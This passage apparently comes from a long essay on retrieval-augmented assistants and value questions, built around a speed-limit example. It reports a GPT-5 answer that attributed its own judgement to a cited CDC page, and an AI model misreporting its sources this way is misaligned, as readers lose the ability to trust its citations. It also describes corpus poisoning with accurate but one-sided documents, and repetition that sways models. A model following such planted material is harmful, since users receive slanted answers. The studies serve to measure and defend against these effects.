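The first two premises are about what source filters do, so they depend on how people build credibility ratings. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat, all with web search on, using 100 claims about health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local issues. They gave each assistant every claim in six phrasings, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from a user who believed it.

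The researchers then rated the websites that the assistants cited. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose data cover about 8,000 sites, and classified other sites by type. Government and research sites counted as credible, social media as mixed, and disinformation sites as low. Their main measure is

credibility rate = cited sources rated "mostly factual" or better ÷ all rated sources cited

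Perplexity scored 86.3%, Qwen Chat 80.0%, GPT-4o 75.2% and GPT-5 71.4%. Low-credibility sources made up between 0.7% (Perplexity) and 2.3% (GPT-4o) of citations. These low percentages are encouraging because the claims came from topics that attract misinformation. The assistants were those of late 2025, so today's systems can mostly keep unreliable websites out of their answers.

We can learn little about judgements from a high credibility rate, however, because the study excludes them. Vykopal and colleagues define a claim as a statement that someone can verify as true or false. To test whether the cited pages supported the answers, they split each answer into small pieces and checked only those that a model had labelled as facts or claims. The share of pieces with neither label, which got no score, ranged from 11% for Perplexity to 24% for Qwen Chat. Many of these pieces were opinions,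 questions or remarks about the answer itself.

Questions of fact and value can't always be kept apart. One of the 100 claims states that countries like Luxembourg "unfairly benefit from the EU budget" because they receive far more than they pay in. Accounts can settle what Luxembourg pays and receives. Whether any difference is unfair depends on whether a country's receipts ought to match its payments, and whether money spent on EU offices in Luxembourg should count as a benefit to the country. As premise 2 implies, a website could have a perfect record on budget figures without having any record on fairness.

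Premise 1 is weaker. Vykopal and colleagues concede that reliability ratings like these "embed judgments about media reliability and political orientation" and may reflect regional or cultural biases. They also mention an analysis of more than 65,000 assistant responses, in which left-leaning and centrist sources often had higher reliability ratings. Those outlets may be more accurate, or the raters may share their outlook, and the correlation alone can't show which. Either way, a filter that uses the ratings may change the mix of opinions that reaches the generator, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

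### Matching the source to the question

A more careful filter would check a source's fit to the question as well as its reliability. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, built a scoring scheme that does this. They put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten models with web search and scored 761,495 of the resulting citations.

One of their grids compares what the user wants with what the cited page is for, on a scale from 1 (conflict) to 5 (direct match). These are its scores for three of the five kinds of question:

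| Purpose of the cited page | Looking up a fact | Comparing options | Seeking an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote a product | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Inform | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Give instructions | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Report an event | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Host a discussion | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Give an opinion | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Ten researchers in information retrieval and library science rated the same cells independently, and their consensus was always within less than two points of the grid. The scheme can rate an opinion piece as the right source for one question and the wrong source for another, which a single reliability score can't do. But it rates kinds of page, not the views expressed on them, so two columns that reach opposite conclusions about the speed limit would both get a 5.

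The classifying model might not treat the resident's question as a request for opinion. Its instructions put questions about whether something is good, appropriate or worth doing under "comparison", which they describe as resolvable by criteria that people can identify and share. The model could well put "Should our city lower its speed limit?" there. Neutral information would then score highest, and a column would score no higher than an advertisement. This ranking makes sense if everybody agrees on the criteria, but the residents don't agree on *v*.

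A second grid scores how well a type of source suits a subject. Blogs and social media get 1 for medicine and law but 4 for everyday matters such as cooking. Seo and colleagues say the scores differ partly because bad medical information does more harm than a bad recipe. Rudner applied the same reasoning to drugs and belt buckles. The ratings therefore already include a judgement about how bad a mistake would be.

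The two grids can also conflict. Suppose someone asks how other patients came to feel about refusing further cancer treatment. A patient's blog would score 5 for purpose, because the question asks for lived experience, and 1 for suitability, because it is a blog about medicine. Seo and colleagues count any score of 1 or 2 as a failure, so a builder who used the suitability grid to filter sources would exclude the accounts that best answer the question.

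Pages written to give an opinion made up only 0.8% of the citations, but this doesn't show that models avoid opinions. Seo and colleagues chose communities where companies have a reason to influence the answers, and left out the philosophy community because companies have no such reason there. Their software also failed to open about two thirds of the forum pages it tried.

The values in these ratings mostly concern which institutions deserve trust and which mistakes do the most harm, and don't include a view on how many hours of delay a life is worth. So Premise 1 needs a qualification. A filter selects for accuracy as its designers define and weigh it, and may favour some political views in doing so. This doesn't help the builder who hoped the filter would supply the missing judgement, because even if a filter happens to favour one side of the speed-limit debate, that side's accuracy on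 other matters doesn't show that it is right about *v*.

### A judgement with an official citation

Choosing a good source also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. Seo and colleagues found that GPT-5 rarely cited unsuitable types of source (8.0% of its citations), but 42.3% of its citations failed the check against the cited page. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. The method may explain part of the gap in failed checks. For OpenAI's models, the researchers extracted the two sentences before each citation marker, which could include text the citation wasn't meant to cover, whereas Anthropic's models return the cited passage directly.

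A GPT-5 answer shows how a value judgement can enter even when the source would pass any reliability filter. GPT-5 was asked what definition of "significant" would make it true that 99% of people infected with Covid-19 have no significant illness. It replied that about 99.4% did not die, but that counting only deaths was "a trivially narrow standard". It cited a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page that estimates 146.6 million infections, 7.5 million hospitalisations and 921,000 deaths.

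Seo and colleagues gave the source the highest rating but scored the sentence as fabricated, because neither the percentage nor the criticism appears on the page. That seems harsh on the percentage, since dividing the deaths by the infections gives 0.6%. But "trivially narrow" can't be calculated from those three estimates. Most readers would probably agree with the criticism, but GPT-5 attributed its own judgement to a government agency.

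### From "is" to "ought"

The philosopher David Hume complained about a similar move in 1739. He observed that writers on morality reason for a while about what is the case, then suddenly start writing about what ought to be. He thought this change needed an explanation, because it seemed inconceivable that an "ought" could be deduced from statements of an entirely different kind. Philosophers now use the name Hume's Law for the claim that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion. Premises entail a conclusion if it cannot be false when they are all true.

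Hume's point implies that the two speed-limit figures don't entail that the city ought to lower the limit. Someone can accept both figures and reject that conclusion without contradicting themselves. To be valid, the argument needs a normative premise, such as "The city ought to make any change whose prevented deaths are worth more than the time it costs, and one death is worth more than 200,000 hours."

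In 1960 Arthur Prior, a logician from New Zealand, showed that Hume's Law is surprisingly hard to state correctly. Consider this argument:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- Therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

It is valid, because any statement entails "either that statement or something else". If the either-or sentence is normative, a descriptive premise has entailed a normative conclusion. Suppose instead that the either-or sentence is descriptive. Then this second argument causes the trouble:

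- Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- Tea-drinking is not common in England.
- Therefore, all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This argument is also valid, and it now has two descriptive premises and a normative conclusion. However we classify the either-or sentence, one of the two arguments breaks Hume's Law.

Neither argument gives a usable recommendation. In *Barriers to Entailment*, a 2025 review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Charles Pigden points out that the "ought" in the first argument is irrelevant to its validity, since the argument would be just as valid if the wording were that New Zealanders ought to be "praised pampered and preserved". Someone who knows that tea-drinking isn't common has no reason to accept the either-or sentence in the second argument unless they already think New Zealanders ought to be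 shot.

Logicians have tried to find a version of Hume's Law that such cases don't refute. In *Barriers to Implication* (2010), Russell and Restall treated it as one of several similar barriers. For example, statements about particular things don't entail a statement about everything, and statements about the past don't entail statements about the future. Their version classified Prior's either-or sentence as neither descriptive nor normative, so it left open whether facts could entail it.

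*How to Prove Hume's Law* (Russell, 2022) proves that non-normative premises never entail a normative conclusion, with one exception. The proof uses a set of possible worlds, some of which are marked "superb". "It ought to be that *A*" is true when *A* holds in every superb world. Russell counts a sentence as normative if changing which worlds are superb, while keeping all the facts the same, can turn it from true to false. The exception is a conclusion that would stay true in every situation where the premises are true, whichever worlds were superb.

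The speed limit example proves that the facts don't entail the recommendation. Suppose both figures are correct and the city is free to choose. If only worlds where the city lowers the limit count as superb, then "The city ought to lower the limit" is true. If only worlds where the city keeps the limit count as superb, that recommendation is false, even though the deaths and hours are unchanged and the facts are still true.

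Russell's definition makes Prior's either-or sentence normative. The first tea argument then falls under the exception, because if tea-drinking is common, the either-or sentence is true whatever the norms are. The second argument is no longer a counterexample, because one of its premises is normative.

The exception is broader than it may first appear, because Russell's definition lets the new set of superb worlds be the same as the old one. The exception therefore applies in exactly those cases where descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion. Her theorem doesn't rule out such cases, but it implies that facts can entail an "ought" claim only if, given those facts, the claim would hold under any norms. That is still enough for premise 3, because a recommendation that holds under any norms can't be a choice between options on which people with different values disagree.

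Some of the exceptions matter in practice. George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that if "ought" implies "can", then "cannot" implies "not obliged to". So if the retriever finds that Mill Road belongs to a national highways agency and the city has no power over its speed limit, then the city has no obligation to lower it. Vranas (2010) goes further in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, concluding that Hume's Law is false because "*A* is necessary" entails "*A* is obligatory". But both cases concern things the city can't do or can't avoid. Such facts are useful for ruling out options, but they don't determine which of the remaining options the city should choose. This is why premise 3 is limited to substantive recommendations.

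### Promises and weaker kinds of support

In 1964, the American philosopher John Searle tried to derive a substantive "ought" from a statement of fact. In his example, Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars." Jones has therefore promised to pay, which means he has placed himself under an obligation to pay. So he is under that obligation, and, other things being equal, he ought to pay. The first premise just reports what Jones said, and the later steps seem to rely only on what a promise is.

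R. M. Hare and other critics replied that the derivation works only for people who already accept that promises create obligations. An anthropologist could report that a society treats certain words as creating obligations without agreeing that they do. The obligation doesn't follow if "Jones promised" means only that he said such words, and if it means that he now owes the money, the sentence is already normative. Searle's defenders can answer that understanding what a promise is requires understanding that it creates an obligation, so the dispute partly repeats the one about thick terms such as "cruel".

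Even if Searle is right, his result wouldn't settle the resident's question. Suppose the retriever finds that the mayor promised before the election to lower the limit. On Searle's view, it follows that the mayor ought to lower it, other things being equal. But they aren't equal, because the change would lose 400,000 hours. The promise is a reason to lower the limit, but it doesn't determine how much that reason weighs against the lost hours.

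Another objection is that entailment is the wrong test, since retrieval systems rarely deduce anything. Crash records from ten cities support the prediction that a lower speed limit will reduce injuries in an eleventh, even though they don't entail it. Perhaps facts can also support a recommendation without entailing it.

The figures can support a recommendation, but only once *v* has a value. Suppose two residents accept both figures, but one puts *v* at 100,000 and the other at 300,000. With one resident's value, the figures support keeping the limit, and with the other's, they support lowering it. If two engineers disagreed about the number of deaths prevented, records from more cities should bring them closer together. But more records of deaths and delays wouldn't resolve the residents' disagreement, because even strong evidence about deaths and delays doesn't supply a value for *v*.

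### Could a filter find people who judge well?

Premise 4 applies when the filter admits sources that make judgements. For example, two newspaper columnists who have never had to correct a fact might both report 2 deaths and 400,000 hours but disagree about whether the city should lower the limit. Their factual records are identical, so the records can't be a reason to side with either.

Differences between the columnists' factual records do matter. If one columnist claims that the change would prevent 20 deaths, her recommendation rests on a false figure, and a reader should discount it. But that doesn't show that the city should keep the limit. She might correct the figure and reach the same conclusion, because she thinks preventing even 2 deaths is worth 400,000 hours. Premise 4 is therefore only that a factual record is not a *sufficient* reason to prefer a judgement.

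A more ambitious proposal is to filter for good judgement directly. Some people seem wiser about moral questions than others, and if a system could identify them, it could rank their views highly, as it does the findings of good laboratories. Philosophers have discussed whether people should rely on others in this way in the debate over moral testimony.

Alison Hills argued in 2009 that there is something wrong with simply taking another person's word on a moral question. In her example, Eleanor wonders whether eating meat is wrong, asks a friend she knows to be reliable, and accepts the friend's answer that it is. Hills allows that Eleanor might gain knowledge this way, but argues that she lacks moral understanding, a grasp of the reasons that would let her explain the verdict and apply it to new cases. On this view, a perfect filter for wise sources would still give the resident too little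 if it delivered only their verdict, because a resident who has to defend a position at a council meeting needs the reasons. Retrieval could also supply those reasons, which the resident could then weigh without deferring to anyone.

David Enoch defended moral deference in 2014. He argued that when a decision could wrong other people, reducing that risk matters more than reaching the answer through one's own understanding. In his central case, someone deciding whether to support a war knows that a friend has better moral judgement about wars. Refusing the friend's guidance for the sake of one's own understanding would put other people at risk for a personal benefit. The argument also applies to speed limits, where the people at risk are pedestrians.

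Hills and Enoch both assume that the person already knows whom to trust. Sarah McGrath examined that assumption in work published in 2008 and 2011. People can tell that a weather forecaster is good by seeing whether it rained, but they have no comparable independent check on a moral judgement. To find out whether someone is usually right about moral questions, they have to compare that person's answers with their own moral views.

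A builder looking for a way around McGrath's problem might try signs of good judgement that don't mention any moral conclusion:

- **Consistency** rules out people who change their principles to suit each case. But someone who thinks no delay is ever worth accepting can be perfectly consistent, and so can someone who thinks drivers' time always comes first.
- **Being well informed** helps when people disagree because one of them is missing a fact. The two columnists are equally well informed.
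- **Having nothing to gain** removes some obvious bias. It could also remove bus drivers and bereaved parents, who know most about what is at stake, and deciding that their involvement disqualifies them is itself a judgement.
- **A good record on past moral questions** seems closest to what a filter needs. For instance, the system could favour traditions of thought that opposed slavery early. But to count this as a success, the builder has to put "slavery is wrong" into the test.

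The last of these means that the filter gets its standard from the builder. That isn't an objection to the test, since "slavery is wrong" is as secure as any moral standard. But the standard helps less as the cases become less alike. Two people who condemn slavery can still disagree about whether a death is worth 100,000 or 300,000 hours of travel.

Enoch's case suggests that a person could judge a friend by comparing the friend's past verdicts with the views the person eventually reached after long reflection. A system could similarly find writers whose verdicts on earlier local disputes match those the resident still endorses. This might be a good way to suggest further reading, but the standard would come from the resident, and the system would find different writers for another resident. Premise 4 therefore holds in this form: a filter can select for good judgement only if somebody first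 gives it a standard of good judgement, and a record of factual accuracy isn't one.

### Why values need not be arbitrary

None of this implies that one answer about *v* is as good as any other. Russell and Restall compare this barrier with others, such as the one between past and future. Statements about the past don't entail statements about the future, but nobody concludes that a weather forecast is as arbitrary as a guess. An argument with a gap in entailment needs another premise, and some candidates for that premise may be more reasonable than others. Someone who believes *v* has a correct value can accept all four premises and hold that people should look for that value by moral argument, since a website's rating won't reveal it.

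People can argue about *v* in ordinary ways, such as by testing one judgement against another. Suppose that last year the city built a barrier that prevents one death a year and adds 300,000 hours to journeys, and that most councillors thought it was worth it. Anyone who agreed but now refuses to accept 200,000 hours per death on Mill Road has to point to a relevant difference between the cases or change one of the judgements. This doesn't prove that 300,000 was right.

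Facts can also change what people value. A driver who learns what a serious brain injury does to a family may come to think that preventing one is worth more delay, and a councillor who learns that home carers lose pay when visits take longer may give delay more weight. This is another reason accurate sources matter, although their accuracy doesn't determine how much anyone's values should change.

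The facts can settle what to do even when people still disagree about values. If the change prevented 20 deaths a year instead of 2, it would be worth making whenever *v* exceeded 20,000 hours, so the residents who put *v* at 100,000 and 300,000 would both support it. If it prevented no deaths, both would oppose it on these grounds. They disagree about what to do only when the number of hours per death prevented lies between their two figures, and a source filter that corrects a bad estimate can move that number out of the range.

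## How accurate sources can still produce a one-sided answer

A one-sided choice of facts can settle the speed-limit question even if every statement is true. When the answer includes both the deaths prevented and the hours added to journeys, the case for lowering the limit depends on whether 2 × *v* > 400,000, where *v* is the number of hours of travel that one prevented death is worth. If the retriever returns five accurate passages about deaths and none about journey times, the test becomes 2 × *v* > 0, which holds for anyone who gives a life any value. Residents who put *v* at 100,000 and 300,000 would then both say yes, although the first would say no if she knew about the hours.

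Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, measured how much this kind of imbalance changes a working system's answers. They used 210 disputed questions, five on each of 42 topics, such as standardised testing and over-the-counter birth control. They started with human-written debate passages, 738 for and 740 against. They then added documents arguing for one side, and repeated the experiment with documents for the other side.

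The added documents were one-sided but accurate, as far as anyone checked. Two people examined 252 of the 588. After a review of doubtful cases, they judged that the supplied sources supported every checkable claim in all 252, and that each document clearly took the intended side. A filter that removes only false claims would have kept all 252.

A separate model, GPT-5 mini, labelled each answer as for, against or neutral. The stance score is

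(answers for − answers against) ÷ all labelled answers

so it runs from −1, if every answer is against, to +1, if every answer is for. Yang and colleagues left out refusals, because counting them as neutral would make a system look balanced when it had merely stopped answering. On a sample of 50 earlier answers, GPT-5 mini's labels matched human-reviewed ones 45 times.

Before the additions, a system using Claude Opus 4.8 scored +0.043, or nine more answers for than against. When the added documents made up 18.9% of the debate passages on the average topic, the score moved to +0.373 in one direction (78 more for than against, out of 209 labelled answers) and −0.325 in the other (68 more against than for). At a share of 6.4%, the scores were already +0.115 and −0.129, and they moved further from zero with each increase in the share.

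The added documents had this effect even though they supplied, on average, only 1.7 of the five passages the generator received per question in the first case and 1.4 in the second. Yang and colleagues also tested four other generators, from DeepSeek, Google, Moonshot and Meta. Answers from all four shifted in the direction the added documents argued, but by different amounts. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached +0.495, while Google's Gemma 4 reached only −0.095 when the added documents argued against.

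Yang and colleagues treat the additions as an attack by someone who wants to sway the system. A corpus could also become lopsided without an attacker, for instance if people on one side of a local dispute have more time to write.

### Why accuracy scores miss the tilt

Fact-checks and faithfulness scores test only the claims an answer makes, so an answer about lower speed limits can get a perfect score without mentioning the added travel time. When the retrieved passages are one-sided, a generator that follows them closely will produce a one-sided answer, and can even earn a higher faithfulness score for doing so.

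Yang and colleagues tested whether their correction, described below, would harm answers when nobody had tampered with the corpus. GPT-5.4 rated the answers on five-point scales, with no indication of which system wrote them. With the correction, the rating for coverage of the relevant arguments rose from 3.995 to 4.505, while the rating for support from sources fell slightly, from 4.805 to 4.786. A builder who tracked only the support rating would have missed the gain in coverage.

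The stance score can also miss one-sided answers because it is an average over many questions. If 105 answers argued only for and 105 argued only against, the score would be 0, even though every reader would have received only one side. Yang and colleagues warn that a score statistically indistinguishable from 0 doesn't establish balance.

Checking individual answers requires a different measure. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, split each answer to a debate question into statements and labelled each as for, against or neutral. They counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against. By this test, GPT-5's deep research mode, which searches repeatedly before writing a long report, was one-sided on 54.7% of debate questions. The figure was 63.1% for You.com's equivalent and 94.8% for Microsoft Copilot's.

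These are high rates for a lenient test, since an answer with nine statements in favour and one against would pass. But the questions' wording favoured one side, so some of the one-sidedness may come from models agreeing with the user rather than from the documents they retrieved. The systems tested are also about a year old.

### Asking for balance and selecting for it

The cheapest correction is to tell the generator to be fair. Yang and colleagues added an instruction which warned that the documents might over-represent one position and asked the model to weigh the strongest evidence on each side. They compared it with several ways of choosing the five passages, all at the 18.9% share:

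| What the generator received | Score when additions argue for | Score when additions argue against |
|---|---|---|
| Top five passages | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five, plus the instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Five at random from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| Five chosen for diverse content | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Two for, two against, one neutral | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Two for, two against, one neutral, plus the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

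The instruction did little by itself, probably because the model was also told to use only the documents it received. It could give less weight to a forceful passage, but it couldn't add an argument that none of the five documents contained.

Choosing passages by stance accounted for most of the improvement. A small classifier, which runs on the builder's own machine, first labels the top 20 passages as for, against or neutral towards the question. The system then takes the two highest-ranked passages on each side and the highest-ranked neutral one. If a category has too few passages, the system searches down to rank 50, then fills any remaining gap with the next-best passages of any stance. On a graphics processor, labelling 20 passages took about 0.09 seconds, or 1.5% of the time the generator needed to write an answer.

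Many search systems already use a method that sounds similar, called diversity reranking. The version in the table, maximal marginal relevance, picks passages one at a time. With equal weights, it scores each candidate *d* for a question *q* as

0.5 × sim(*q*, *d*) − 0.5 × (the highest similarity between *d* and any passage already chosen)

A retrieval method that penalises repeated content can still select passages that take the same stance. For example, it could select one column supporting a lower speed limit because of noise and another supporting it because of injuries, since their content differs. It might also leave out a column that disputes the injury argument, because that column uses many of the same words as the one it answers.

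When the added documents argued against, diversity reranking gave the generator fewer of them than the stance quota did (0.9 vs. 1.0 per question), but its answers still leaned further (−0.148 vs. +0.038). The number of added documents therefore doesn't explain the tilt by itself, and the makeup of the whole set matters. When the added documents argued in favor, the quota's advantage over diversity reranking was too small to distinguish from chance.

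The quota depends on the classifier, which can be wrong. One question asked whether electronic voting machines are the best way to vote. Two of the passages defended the machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier mistook the hostile tone for opposition to the machines. The system therefore recorded two passages for, two against and one neutral, when the generator had actually received four for and one neutral. At least one of the five passages was mislabeled for 30.5% of the questions in one set of 210 and 23.3% in the other set of 210.

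A quota also can't supply passages that the corpus lacks. For one question about birth control, the classifier found no neutral passage among the top 50, so the system sent three passages for and two against. Yang and colleagues report ten such cases in 420. The number is low because their corpus has plenty of material on both sides, which a council's document store may not have.

The experiment used English text, one retriever and one collection of debate questions. A language model wrote the added documents, which varied much less in length than the human ones. The exact scores may therefore not carry over to other systems. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over, since it appeared with all five generators. The next section discusses whether equal numbers on each side are the right target.

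### Which passages a model follows

A generator given two passages for a claim and two against it still has to weight each one. In an early study of this, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models a disputed yes-or-no question with one web passage supporting each answer, and recorded which passage the model's answer agreed with. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings with opposing passages in which the model's answer agreed with it.

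Wan and colleagues then edited the passages. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either made no difference or lowered the win rate. Adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question raised it. They concluded that models rely too much on relevance and too little on the signs of quality that people look for. But the five models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are several generations old and had to answer yes or no from only two passages. The pattern also wasn't uniform, since passages more similar to the question had higher win rates in every model except GPT-4.

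Wan and colleagues showed the models no information about who had published each passage. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested that separately, using invented facts so that nothing learned in training could help. They showed 13 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a fictional person's profession. They measured how much the probability of an answer changed when each table was credited to a source:

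source preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, with no sources named)

If crediting table A to a government agency and table B to a social media user raises the probability of answer A from 0.50 to 0.65, the preference for the agency is 0.15. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. This preference works like an undocumented source filter inside the generator.

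Repetition could overturn the models' ranking of sources. When the social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to preferring it over the government's, although the second copy came from the same user and added no information. The average preference shifted by 30 points, compared with only 6 when two different users shared a single copy of the table, giving it two actual sources. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking.

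Schuster and colleagues deliberately left out questions of preference, so the same ranking may not apply to questions of judgement. If it does, the system would give the resident an answer that weights a ministry's view of the speed limit above a bereaved parent's, and a press release reprinted on four local news sites above both. Favouring the ministry would be sensible for the number of crashes, but it is much harder to defend for the value of *v*, where the ministry has authority only in that it may be entitled to decide.

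### Outlook and vocabulary

Documents can also affect an answer through their vocabulary and emphasis. *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis* (Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues, 2026) studied this with about 1,100 academic articles on Covid-19 from 2020 to 2022. Some promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, and the rest followed accepted medical standards.

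Researchers first looked for pairs of words that tend to occur near each other, then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of pairs that appear in the same articles. An expert read the most typical articles for each group and described the outlook they shared. This produced three contrasts. One was between articles endorsing disputed drugs and articles about the pandemic's effect on mental health.

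Four models then answered questions with and without articles from a given pole. The average similarity in meaning between answers and articles (where 1 is the closest match) rose from 0.80 to 0.87 for the disputed drugs and from 0.73 to 0.83 for mental health. It stayed at 0.78 for research ethics.

These figures are weaker evidence than the stance scores. An answer that discussed the retrieved articles to reject them would also resemble them more closely than an answer written without them. The opposite poles also don't represent opposite opinions. The study shows that an answer adopts the subject matter and language of its sources, but it can't show how often the answer adopts their conclusions.

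A follow-up by much of the same group, *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Salari, Amamou and colleagues, 2026), tested whether changing the generator's temperature could reduce the effect. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. With retrieval, answers generally resembled the articles least at the lowest temperature, but the differences were small. For Qwen2.5, whose answers stayed closest to the articles, the score for similarity in meaning was above 0.85 at every temperature and peaked at 0.864.

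The prompt mattered more. When Salari and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to stay strictly neutral and not to reflect the outlook of the articles, similarity fell, most in vocabulary and least in meaning. This result and the small effect of Yang and colleagues' instruction are both consistent with the idea that a prompt can change how an answer sounds more easily than it can change the material behind it. Both studies by Salari's group used older, smaller models, and the group acknowledges in the second that human readers may be needed to confirm the findings from the similarity scores.

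### Could the model correct the passages itself?

A capable model has read far more than five passages, so it may already know the arguments they omit. This is a fair objection to the main experiment, because Yang and colleagues' prompt allowed only the retrieved documents and forbade the model to call them insufficient. The scores therefore don't show what Claude Opus 4.8 would have written if it had been free to add the other side. Given five passages about injuries, it would very likely have added that slower traffic makes trips longer.

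Builders restrict models to the retrieved documents because readers can't check a sentence that comes from the model's memory. That memory is also least useful for local matters, such as how a lower speed limit would affect one bus route. A builder could let the model name an argument missing from the documents and then search for a source, so readers could still check the answer.

A model that can search further may not do so. The deep research systems that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested could search again at any point, yet more than half of their debate answers were one-sided. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) reports that, for factual claims, models also differ in how they handle conflicts between what they learned in training and what they retrieve. A builder would therefore have to test the particular model.

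It is also difficult to tell whether the documents changed a model's answer or the model already agreed with them. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer as most of the documents in 69% of cases. But its average probability of answering yes was only 0.074 higher with the documents than without them, with a margin of error of 0.084. Some of the agreement may therefore come from cases where the model already favored the majority's answer.

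A one-sided answer to a factual question can at least be corrected against the evidence, but a model may not make that correction. In Salari and colleagues' study of Covid-19 articles, Gemini 2.0 was first given an ordinary prompt and no articles, and it said that trials had found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin. When the prompt described the outlook of the articles that favoured the drugs and told the model to reflect it, Gemini called the combination promising. The model was following an instruction rather than a retrieved passage, but its knowledge of the trials didn't prevent a misleading answer.

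For a judgement question, the model could still supply a consideration missing from the passages, but if it also weighed the considerations, it would be correcting the passages towards its own leanings. *MillStone* (2025), a test of how models respond to arguments on contested issues, found that these leanings differ between models. Claude Opus 4 strongly opposed school uniforms while the other models did not, and Gemini 2.0 Flash opposed tenure for teachers. Claude Opus 4 also often refused to take a side when asked directly, but it stopped refusing once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. Because retrieval routinely puts arguments in the prompt, a model that seems suitably reluctant in testing may give verdicts once it is connected to a corpus.

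## Retrieving the range of opinion on a question

No choice of sources settles how much delay a prevented death is worth, so a system could instead show the resident how people's views are distributed. Agrawal and colleagues propose this for opinion questions in general, because a system that converges on one answer can give a false impression of consensus.

Agrawal and colleagues base their argument on two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so evidence reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variation, here differences between people, and remains however much evidence anyone collects. If the resident asks how many crashes Mill Road had last year, better records narrow the possible answers to one number. If the resident asks what the neighbours think of a lower limit, more interviews will give a more accurate picture of how opinion is split,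 such as 70% for and 30% against, but won't narrow the answer to one view. The researchers conclude that a system should reduce its uncertainty about the split but keep the split in its answer.

The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate in practice. Some of the 30% may oppose the change because they believe a wrong crash figure, and might change their minds if they saw the right one. An answer that reported their view without correcting the figure would present a factual mistake as a difference in values.

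### Labelling opinions before anyone searches

Agrawal and colleagues built a system called O-RAG to test the idea. Its extra work happens before indexing:

1. A language model reads a sample of documents and lists the topics people have opinions about. For a forum of online sellers, the list had 98 entries.
2. A model reads every document and labels the opinion on each topic it mentions. The labels cover whether the opinion is positive or negative, how intense it is, what emotions it expresses and how much the matter affects the writer's business.
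3. The model also labels the author by revenue band, experience as a seller ("tenure") and region.
4. The system splits each document by topic and indexes each part with its labels. A post that praises the moderators and complains about fees becomes two entries.

After that, search works as usual. A query about moderators is more likely to match entries about moderators, but no step checks whether the retrieved entries reflect the spread of opinion in the corpus. *WARP* (2026) adds such a step. It compares the opinions in the first results with a target distribution, searches again for under-represented views, and then picks a small set that closely matches the target. On topics with few documents, some versions give up part of this diversity to keep the passages relevant.

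### How far five passages are from a population

Agrawal and colleagues and *WARP* both measure the match with Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. Work here means the share of opinion that has to move, multiplied by how far it moves. Suppose that each view is for (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1). Let P(≤ *x*) be the share of the population with stance *x* or lower, and R(≤ *x*) the same share among the retrieved passages. The simplest version of the distance is then

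|P(≤ −1) − R(≤ −1)| + |P(≤ 0) − R(≤ 0)|

If 70% of residents favour a lower limit and 30% oppose it, both P terms are 0.3. If all five passages are in favour, both R terms are 0, so the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. If two passages are in favour, two are against and one is neutral, the R terms are 0.4 and 0.6, so the distance is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

| Five passages | Distance from the population | Mean stance |
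|---|---|---|
| Five for | 0.6 | +1.0 |
| Two for, two against, one neutral | 0.4 | 0 |
| Four for, one against | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| Three for, one against, one neutral | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| Three for, two against | 0.2 | +0.2 |

The population's mean stance is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. The equal quota, which did best in Yang and colleagues' balancing experiment, has a mean of 0, so it is balanced but doesn't represent these residents. A representative set must lean towards a lower limit, and a builder aiming for a stance score of 0 would count that lean as a fault.

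The table also has a three-way tie. Each passage is 20% of the set, so no five passages can match a 70–30 split exactly, and 0.2 is the smallest distance possible. The measure therefore can't determine whether the opponents should get one passage or two.

Wasserstein distance has the advantage of accounting for the order of opinions. Replacing an opponent's passage with a neutral one moves that share of opinion half as far as replacing it with a supporter's, though someone must first decide that neutral is halfway between the two sides.

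### What the labels changed

Agrawal and colleagues compared O-RAG with an ordinary index of the same documents, which were 6,256 reviews of three hotels and six months of forum posts from about 8,000 sellers. They scored each opinion from −30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive), then measured how far the sentiment of 20 retrieved passages was from that of the whole corpus. O-RAG reduced this distance from 8.87 to 7.24 (18%) on the seller forum, and by 24%, 40% and 48% for the hotels.

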